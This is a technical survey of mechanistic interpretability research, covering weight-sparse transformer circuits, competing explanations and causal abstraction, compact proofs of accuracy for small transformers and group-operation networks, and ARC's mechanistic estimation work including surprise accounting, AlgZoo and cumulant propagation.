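Circuits might be easier to isolate in networks with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained such networks on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

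They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Every neuron or channel got an adjustable number that determined whether it stayed active or was frozen at its mean. Gradient descent adjusted these numbers to minimise

task loss + k × number of active parts

A final search found the fewest parts needed to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary networks with the same pretraining loss. Freezing only the parts in the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

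The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One channel detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first channel to find the mark and copies the second channel's value to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues tested a circuit for closing nested lists by using it to predict an error. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The network should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. The researchers found this error in the complete network and in ordinary networks of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than its low loss, because they had not used the long lists to find it.

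Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable capability. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think it unlikely that such models will match the capability of frontier models, and have begun to connect sparse models to ordinary ones so that they can test circuits found in the sparse model in the ordinary one.

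The circuits also do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found resampling tests much harder to pass than mean-ablation tests. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activity should usually lower a circuit's score. That is plausible, but mean ablation could still raise the score in some cases by removing noise.

### Many explanations for one network

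Two completely different explanations might both pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a network small enough to check exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

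In the network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each of what their neurons compute, or about 45,500 explanations altogether. A search in the opposite direction, from two candidate algorithms to places in the network that could implement them, found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer neurons free for each. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so it constrains explanations far less than ordinary text would. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

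A more general difficulty affects *causal abstraction*, a framework for matching algorithms to networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a good explanation as a faithful simplification of a network's low-level details. To test an explanation, researchers first need an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly represent a variable with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

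Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on this map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to any output. The map can then act like a lookup table, identifying the exact input from the activations and assigning whatever values the algorithm requires.

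Their experiments also tested networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. With a flexible map, an algorithm for the task with two names perfectly matched randomly initialised language models. In a model with 410 million weights, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

### Choosing between explanations

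One reply is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match improved roughly in step with the model's ability and was nearly perfect only after full training. Linear maps therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one. But they can miss features that a network represents nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that such features exist. A reasonable compromise is to report how complex the map is and run the same test on an untrained network.

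Another reply is to judge explanations by more than fit. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) borrow criteria from the philosophy of science. *Accuracy* is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. *Precision* is how narrowly the explanation limits what could be observed. An algorithm that matches a random network as well as a trained one has little precision, because it excludes almost nothing. They also value *unification*, which means connecting separate observations, and *fruitfulness*, which means success on data that nobody had when the explanation was devised. The prediction about long lists is an example.

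*Simplicity* can be measured by the length of a description. For addition modulo 113, a table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. Naming five of the 56 possible frequencies takes about 29 bits, plus a short statement of the Fourier formula. Both descriptions give every answer correctly, but the table has to specify each one separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine the two criteria by calling an explanation *hard to vary* if no small change to it increases

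log(accuracy) − complexity

These criteria are more useful for ruling out lookup tables than for deciding between two compact algorithms. Méloux and colleagues object that one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not identify a single best explanation. Which explanation is simplest also depends on the measure, since the one with the fewest parts may not have the shortest description.

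Researchers need a unique explanation to know which computation produces a network's low loss, at least when the candidate explanations disagree about the intermediate steps, though they may not need one just to predict or control the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four interpretability methods and consider compact proofs especially promising, because using an explanation to prove a guarantee about a network's accuracy favors explanations that are both accurate and short.

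## Proofs of accuracy built from circuit explanations

A compact proof guarantees that a particular trained network reaches at least a certain accuracy, and checking the proof takes less computation than trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs to grade explanations of how a network works. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip much of the checking, so a better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

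### Guaranteed accuracy and proof length

Some bounds on a network's accuracy can be proved without understanding how the network works. Its accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation to show. Running it on every possible input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Running it on only half of the inputs takes half as much, and if it gets all of those right, its accuracy must be at least 50%. An explanation is useful only if it improves on this trade-off between computation and the accuracy that can be proved.

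Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The time researchers spend finding the proof does not count toward this length, as Gross explains in the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025).

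Unlike ordinary ablation, a proof has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of a network could take. Suppose the explained part gives the correct answer a margin of 5, and the rest can lower it by at most 2. The margin is then at least 3, so the network must be right. If the rest could lower it by 6, the program counts the input as an error, even if the network answers it correctly. A wrong explanation can therefore lower the proven bound on accuracy, but the bound still holds.

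Gross and colleagues prove bounds on accuracy, not on loss. They say extending the method to cross-entropy loss takes only a little more work, because both measures depend on the same differences between scores.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The test networks are small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP layers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random initial weights, on fewer than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%. The researchers then applied 102 proof strategies to each network.

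All the networks work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number's attention score rises by 1.236 when the number increases by 1, which multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by e^1.236, or about 3.4. Given 20, 23, 5 and 22, the head puts 76% of its attention on 23, 22% on 22, 2% on 20 and almost none on 5. Copying then gives 23 the highest output score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

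The order of the numbers has little influence, and so does a direct connection that carries the last number past the head to the output. Removing the effect of order on attention changed average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

### How understanding shortens the proof

The first shortcut comes from the way the head combines numbers. Ignoring the small effects of order, the correct answer scores higher than a given wrong one when a sum with one term per position is positive. For the input 12, 30, 50, 41, this sum is exactly halfway between the sums for 12, 12, 50, 41 and 30, 30, 50, 41. If the network is right on both of those, it must also be right on the original.

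The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of such combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. For each combination, the program assumes the least favourable order. It computes the attention and copying tables once and reuses them. In the AXRP interview, Gross says the only insight this step requires is that the network gets the answer by attending to a single number. The proof doesn't use the fact that this number is the largest.

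The sub-cubic proofs use the fact that numbers well below the largest receive little attention. Three numbers that are each 5 below the largest receive only about 0.6% of the attention combined, so the program can assume the worst about what such numbers contribute without checking each one. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the input as an error.

Some knowledge about a network raises the bound without making the proof longer. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same number. The first contributes 0 to the margin if the number is small and 10 if it is large. The second contributes about 10 if the number is small and about 0 if it is large, varying by at most 1 in each case. The total is always at least 9. But a program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 1 = −1, because it treats the number as small in the first part and large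 in the second. If the program first moves the second part's average for each case into the first part, the first part contributes 10 in both cases and only the variation of at most 1 is left in the second, so the bound is 9.

The table shows how much this helps, along with the other main results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
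|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 0.349 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 0.675 | 2^22 | 2^12 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The advantage grows with longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Sampling estimated 99.5%, but a sample can miss rare failures that a proof has to account for.

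"Simplified attention" in the table means replacing the full set of attention scores, one for every pair of numbers, with little more than one score for each number's size. This simplification describes some networks more accurately than others. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be higher for networks that the simplification described better, as one would expect if the bound measures how good the explanation is.

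Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave weaker bounds on accuracy. Gross and colleagues compare this to compression, where a shorter description usually loses some detail. So a bound of 0.70 from a short proof does not imply a worse explanation than a bound of 0.95 from a long one, and a fair comparison needs proofs of similar length.

### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table, *unexplained dimensionality*, is an attempt to measure understanding separately from the bound. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely if the assumptions behind the proof were exactly right.

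The brute-force proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof splits the network into attention, copying and the direct connection. This leaves three 64 × 64 tables, plus two 64 × 4 tables for the effects of token order. The five tables have 12,800 entries in total, close to 2^14.

Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. The parts that were hard to shorten were also the ones the researchers understood least. For example, they could show that the head copies numbers, but not how its weights pack 64 numbers into 32 dimensions well enough to do so, so they had to multiply out the full table to bound the copying step.

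### How worst-case errors compound

The attention weights contain a strong pattern for the size of each number. Subtracting this pattern leaves a remainder that looks random, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The noise hardly affects the network because its positive and negative parts mostly cancel, but a proof cannot assume that they do.

Suppose the correct answer has a margin of 5, and the noise consists of 100 terms that are each 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the total is typically around 1 or −1, and the answer stays correct. In the worst case, all the signs are negative and the total is −10, so the program has to count the input as an error. It could add up the actual terms for every input, but the proof was supposed to avoid that computation.

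The problem gets worse when one part of a network feeds into another. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a rule for how the error bound grows from layer to layer:

new bound = K × previous bound + error added by this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bounds after one to five layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1. After ten layers the bound is about 2,950. If the layers pass errors on without enlarging them, and the errors have random directions, the real error after five layers is only about 0.2. The network is then almost always right, but the bound is too large to guarantee any accuracy, and researchers call such a bound *vacuous*.

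Gross and colleagues encountered this within a single attention head, whose attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. A simplified version of the whole product worked well. When they instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound vacuous.

Larger networks have layers of neurons between their matrices, so a program can't multiply the matrices together first. Some of the noise comes from circuits that are useful on other inputs, so researchers can't remove it without damaging the network. Superposition makes such interference common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is an open problem to scale the method to larger models with this kind of noise.

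Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up. If so, a correct and useful account of a large network might never lead to a short proof, and a vacuous bound would be poor evidence against the account. In the interview, Gross is more optimistic and says that no fundamental obstacle has turned up so far. One idea is to train networks further to suppress noise that has no function. Another is to arrange their features systematically, so that a program can bound how much the features overlap without comparing every pair (about 50 million pairs for 10,000 features). Other researchers are trying to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour.

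### Rival explanations of group operations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare explanations that seemed to conflict. The networks' task is to combine two elements of a *group*, a set of operations that can be carried out one after another and undone. Modular addition is one example. Wu and colleagues mainly studied the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which gives 14,400 pairs to combine.

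Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks use *representations*, turning each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplying the matrices, much as a modular addition network adds by rotating. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons work with *cosets*, such as the set of all rearrangements that move object 2 to position 4. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the correct answer belongs to its coset. Otherwise, the neuron can raise the scores of answers outside the coset.

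Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects the two accounts. In the simplest case, the network represents the five objects as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement shuffles the points. The network has a neuron for every ordered pair of points, 25 in all. The neuron for points 2 and 4 lowers the score of every answer that moves 2 to 4, but is inactive if the correct answer does so. No neuron therefore lowers the score of the correct answer, while every wrong answer has its score lowered by at least one neuron. Both earlier accounts describe single neurons correctly, but neither specifies how the neurons work together.

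To turn this into a proof, the program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of its symmetry, a single run gives the idealised network's margin for all 14,400 pairs. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. These are the averages for 100 networks:

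| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not reported |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and vacuous for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the explanation. In some, certain pairs of points had no neuron. Others had neurons that did not measure the points along a common direction, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. Without the networks that deviated in such ways, the average bound was 91.7%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers looked for deviations where the proof had already failed. Still, all the networks fitted both earlier descriptions, so the failed proofs revealed differences that those descriptions did not capture.

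The 0% bound for cosets is weaker evidence. A high bound strongly supports an explanation, but a vacuous one may only mean that the proof was clumsy. Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. Intervention tests, by contrast, can appear to support a wrong explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' tests on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

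The new explanation also helps account for which solutions training finds. Two of the available representations have four dimensions, but networks learn one much more often than the other. A complete circuit for the more common one needs 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the other.

### Extensions to language models

People had to write each of these proofs for a particular kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate them automatically from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared list of features. A program could check each feature once instead of every text if features acted independently, but they interact whenever they reach the same neuron. For example, a neuron that receives 3 from one feature and −2 from another outputs 1, but if it received them separately, it would output 3 and 0, for a total of 3.

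The researchers trained crosscoders to reduce such interactions in a story-writing model with 33 million weights. On average, the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The resulting error bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons but still vacuous for the whole model.

Other recent work proves guarantees about the explanation instead of the network's accuracy. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits with provable guarantees in vision models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the largest error a sparse autoencoder can make in one layer of GPT-2 when synonyms replace the words of a sentence. Training the autoencoder against the worst case reduced this bound by about 90% in layer 6.

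The guarantee extends to the whole model only if the inputs covered in each layer include everything the previous layer could produce. In layer 6, the covered region was still about five times too small. The bounds also got worse in later layers, partly because the errors themselves grew. Ladner and Althoff searched for inputs with large errors and found larger errors in later layers.

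## Estimates of performance computed from the weights

A proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts of a network could do, and in larger networks this soon makes the bound useless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported the work on compact proofs, wants to replace the worst case with a best guess. In ARC's view, explaining a network trained to minimise some loss means producing a *mechanistic estimate* of that loss, deduced from the weights without assuming that the network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones.

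Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) instead allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's performance.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds some

In the earlier example, the correct answer has a margin of 5, and 100 noise terms each add 0.1 or −0.1. A proof has to assume the noise totals −10. But if the signs are independent coin flips, the noise reaches −5 only about 3 times in 10 million, so the best guess is that the network is almost always right.

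The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls this kind of argument a *heuristic explanation*. It relies on the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. A newly found connection can therefore change the conclusion. For example, if 90 of the 100 noise terms turned out always to share a sign, the estimated error rate would rise to one half.

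When interpretability researchers find that one curve-detecting neuron feeds another, they assume that no unnoticed neuron cancels the signal. A proof would have to rule out such a neuron.

ARC tried the idea on the network from *Compact Proofs* that finds the largest of several numbers. The heuristic explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are, but they come with no guarantee.

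### Deduction and sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's loss is to average its loss over a random sample of inputs. This works well but doesn't explain why the loss has that value. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer acknowledges that ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour that has been examined. The rule also applies to single neurons and to anything computed from them.

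Winer gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and 520 of them do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator might start by presuming that the share is one half and that one number's result is no evidence about another's. It then corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives 50.000002%. This estimate is much better, because the true share approaches one half as the range grows.

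The same rule can give estimates that look absurd. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, which is almost zero for large n, because nobody has given a reason why the unchecked inputs should also produce 1.

ARC conjectures that if a result would be wildly unlikely under simple heuristic assumptions, some structure explains it. ARC calls this the *no-coincidence principle*. If it holds, there should be a short explanation of why a network always outputs 1, and the estimator can output 1 too once it is given that explanation. Much of ARC's programme depends on this principle.

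### Surprise accounting on a Boolean circuit

How can anyone tell whether an explanation is complete? ARC measures how surprising the result remains. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has 1 bit. The total for an explanation has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts everything in it that "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the result still is. These two quantities correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but they have the same unit, so they can be added.

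ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates among them. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
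| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is treated as a coin flip that came up TRUE. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Specifying the gate takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND.

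The NOT gates in the two halves match in a regular pattern, which makes corresponding signals tend to disagree. By the final gate, the correlation between the halves is −0.125. The final OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which happens 21.9% of the time instead of the 25% expected without the correlation. The pattern covers 15 pairs of signals, so it uses 15 bits, almost exactly as many as it saves.

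The last pattern is that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. If the top half contains "A and B", the bottom half contains "not A or not B", which is true exactly when "A and B" is false. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE, which makes the output always TRUE.

To decide whether a better explanation could need fewer than 23 bits, ARC compares the total surprise with the *bits of optimisation*, a measure of how much selection went into producing the result. Someone who tries 1,024 random circuits and keeps the best one has applied 10 bits, because a search of that size can be expected to find a one-in-1,024 coincidence. If the best circuit's behaviour still had 40 bits of surprise, about 30 bits would remain unexplained. ARC built the example by choosing the top half at random and then fixing the other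 23 choices to match, so an explanation with 23 bits leaves nothing more to explain.

ARC defines full understanding as a total surprise no larger than the bits of optimisation. A lookup table can sometimes meet this standard. If a network has memorised random labels for 50,000 images in 10 classes, the shortest explanation of its training accuracy may be a list of those labels, which contain about 166,000 bits. Such a list would use far more bits than necessary if the network had learned a rule. The standard's weakness is that the bits of optimisation applied by gradient descent are hard to measure. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit, but often a loose one.

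### Networks that find the second-largest number

AlgZoo, which ARC released in 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. In the family that ARC has studied longest, a network reads a sequence of random numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. It reads one number x at a time and updates a short list of activations h:

new h = ReLU(A·h + B·x)

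After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position.

The smallest network that ARC analysed has 10 weights and two neurons. It takes sequences of two numbers, so the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. After it processes x₀ and x₁, its neurons hold max(x₁ − x₀, 0) and max(x₀ − x₁, 0). If x₀ is 3 and x₁ is 1, these values are 0 and 2. The output weights turn them into scores of −2 and 2, so the network correctly outputs the second position.

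The trained network comes close to this. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different coefficients in six regions of the plane. In four regions the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, so the two coefficients there need to be equal. They match to within about 1 part in 2,048. The mismatch tilts the network's boundary away from the line, so the answer is wrong in two thin wedges. Together the wedges cover 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which agrees closely with the measured rate.

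Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to establish this, while the deduction took only a few operations. ARC estimates the surprise at about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the easy regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. Training probably had to select for those near-equalities, so 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, and ARC considers the network fully understood.

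The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Even at this size, checking every region would take too much computation and too many bits, so the researchers used approximate symmetries. Their estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less understand the network, but they are less sure of this than they were for the smaller one.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Some of its features are easy to identify. One neuron approximately holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and another holds how much the latest number has raised that maximum. After 2, 5, 3 and 7, the first holds 5 and the second holds 2. Other neurons hold the maximum with a different number left out. These values are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is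 the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, though it needs 22 neurons.

Even so, the trained network's accuracy remains unexplained. The researchers have described only five of the 16 neurons. Most of the others are densely connected, and the errors in the descriptions grow as the neurons become more complex. Nobody could deduce the accuracy of 95.3% from what is known, or even distinguish it from 90%. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

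The modular addition networks have hundreds of times as many weights, but they were easier to explain, probably because long training with weight decay gave them a very regular algorithm. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. AlgZoo also shows that a convincing list of features can leave out a lot.

### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has compared its methods with sampling. Averaging a network's output over N random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. For a network that is 95.3% accurate, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling in about the same time.

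The estimator G receives the weights θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, which corresponds to N = 1/ε² samples. It also receives a context c, a part of the network's input that stays fixed while the rest, x, varies at random. The explanation may be at most proportional in length to the weights. The principle then requires the following:

- *Time*: G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
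- *Error*: averaged over random contexts, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output over x.
- *Method*: G is mechanistic.

In symbols, with M for the network, the error condition is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

In ARC's first version, the explanation could state the network's average output, and G could copy it. Adding a random context prevents this, because a 100-bit context gives 2^100 different averages, too many to list in an explanation of limited length. To do well, the explanation has to describe something about the network that helps G estimate all of them.

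Deduction may be able to match sampling because a network's deviation from a simple estimate may have a cause that can be described, or may be a coincidence that can be checked directly. Suppose that, by a simple argument, a network with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Different parts of the network may reuse the same inputs and so be correlated, which an explanation can describe. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and by chance 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations give 1. There is then no deeper reason for the 49%, but someone who knows that only 10 bits matter can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations.

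When the estimator can check only 512 combinations, it assumes that the rest are split evenly. Its typical error is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because such gains are modest, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. It hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

The principle is that a good explanation exists, but it doesn't include a method for finding one. A stronger version requires an algorithm that finds the explanation while running alongside training, and that takes about as long as training does. Winer argues that finding the explanation probably requires observing the training process. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Finished weights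 could in principle be just as opaque.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's clearest success so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. The task is to estimate a network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution, given its weights.

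Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks a summary of the whole distribution of activations from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. The summary consists of *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple, exactly known way. The method approximates the ReLU with polynomials.

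The higher orders matter even in a small example. Suppose two independent activations each follow a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. After a ReLU, each has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A neuron in the next layer adds them, so its input has an average of 0.798 and a variance of 0.682. This sum is never negative, so a second ReLU leaves it unchanged and the average stays at 0.798. An estimate that uses only averages and variances treats the sum as a bell curve, part of which lies below zero, and so gives an average of 0.871 after the second ReLU, which is 9% too high.

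Each neuron in a random network sums many weak contributions, so as the network gets wider, the distribution of the neuron's input gets closer to a bell curve and the corrections shrink. With a fixed number of layers, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width and K is the highest order tracked. To achieve this, the method has to separately treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, because they do not shrink with width. Without such adjustments, the error stayed the same however wide the network was.

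Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error ε, their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4.

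The advantage over sampling is even larger for rare events. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers have not optimised the code.

The estimates can also replace sampled losses in training. Wu and colleagues used them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent.

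### Why trained networks are harder

A network with random weights doesn't have a low loss that needs explaining. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step, which is still missing, would be to update the explanation each time gradient descent changes the weights.

Training can create the high-order relationships that cumulant propagation leaves out. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips with values 1 and −1, and C is always their product. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, so the averages and covariances are the same as for three independent coins. An estimator that tracks only averages and covariances will therefore estimate the average of A·B·C as 0, although its true value is 1. Such relationships are weak in a wide random network, but training produces strong ones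 whenever they lower the loss.

Tracking every possible relationship is impossible, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten. The explanation would therefore have to identify the few that matter. ARC's leading idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the methods for random networks apply again. Winer concedes that the group does not fully understand even one nontrivial problem of this kind, and says continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

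### The estimation challenge and a refuted conjecture

In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks. ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best methods would avoid sampling entirely, although the rules allowed any approach. The leading entries for the warm-up networks, which had eight hidden layers, appeared to combine cumulant propagation with small learned networks.

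The next phase used 32 layers of width 256, and the prediction failed. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. This fits a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the squared error grows like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of layers. At K = 3, going from 4 to 32 layers would multiply the squared error by 512.

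The organisers then switched to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, is now 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which those methods had done well. A win for cumulant methods in this phase would be weak evidence of how well they work on deep, narrow networks. Submissions closed on 17 October.

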